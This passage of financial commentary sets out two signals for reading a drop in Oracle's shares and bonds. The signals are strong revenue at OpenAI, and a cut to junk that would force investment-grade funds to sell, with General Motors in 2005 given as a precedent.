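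- **Results from big customers.** Strong revenue at OpenAI should lift both Oracle's shares and its bonds if doubts about the value of the business are behind the fall. If good news of this kind leads Oracle to borrow and build even more, its shares could rise while its bonds fall.
- **A cut in Oracle's rating to junk.** Funds limited to investment-grade debt might then have to sell billions of dollars of its bonds. If the bonds fell sharply and recovered within weeks while the shares barely moved, forced selling would be the likely cause, as it probably was at General Motors in 2005.
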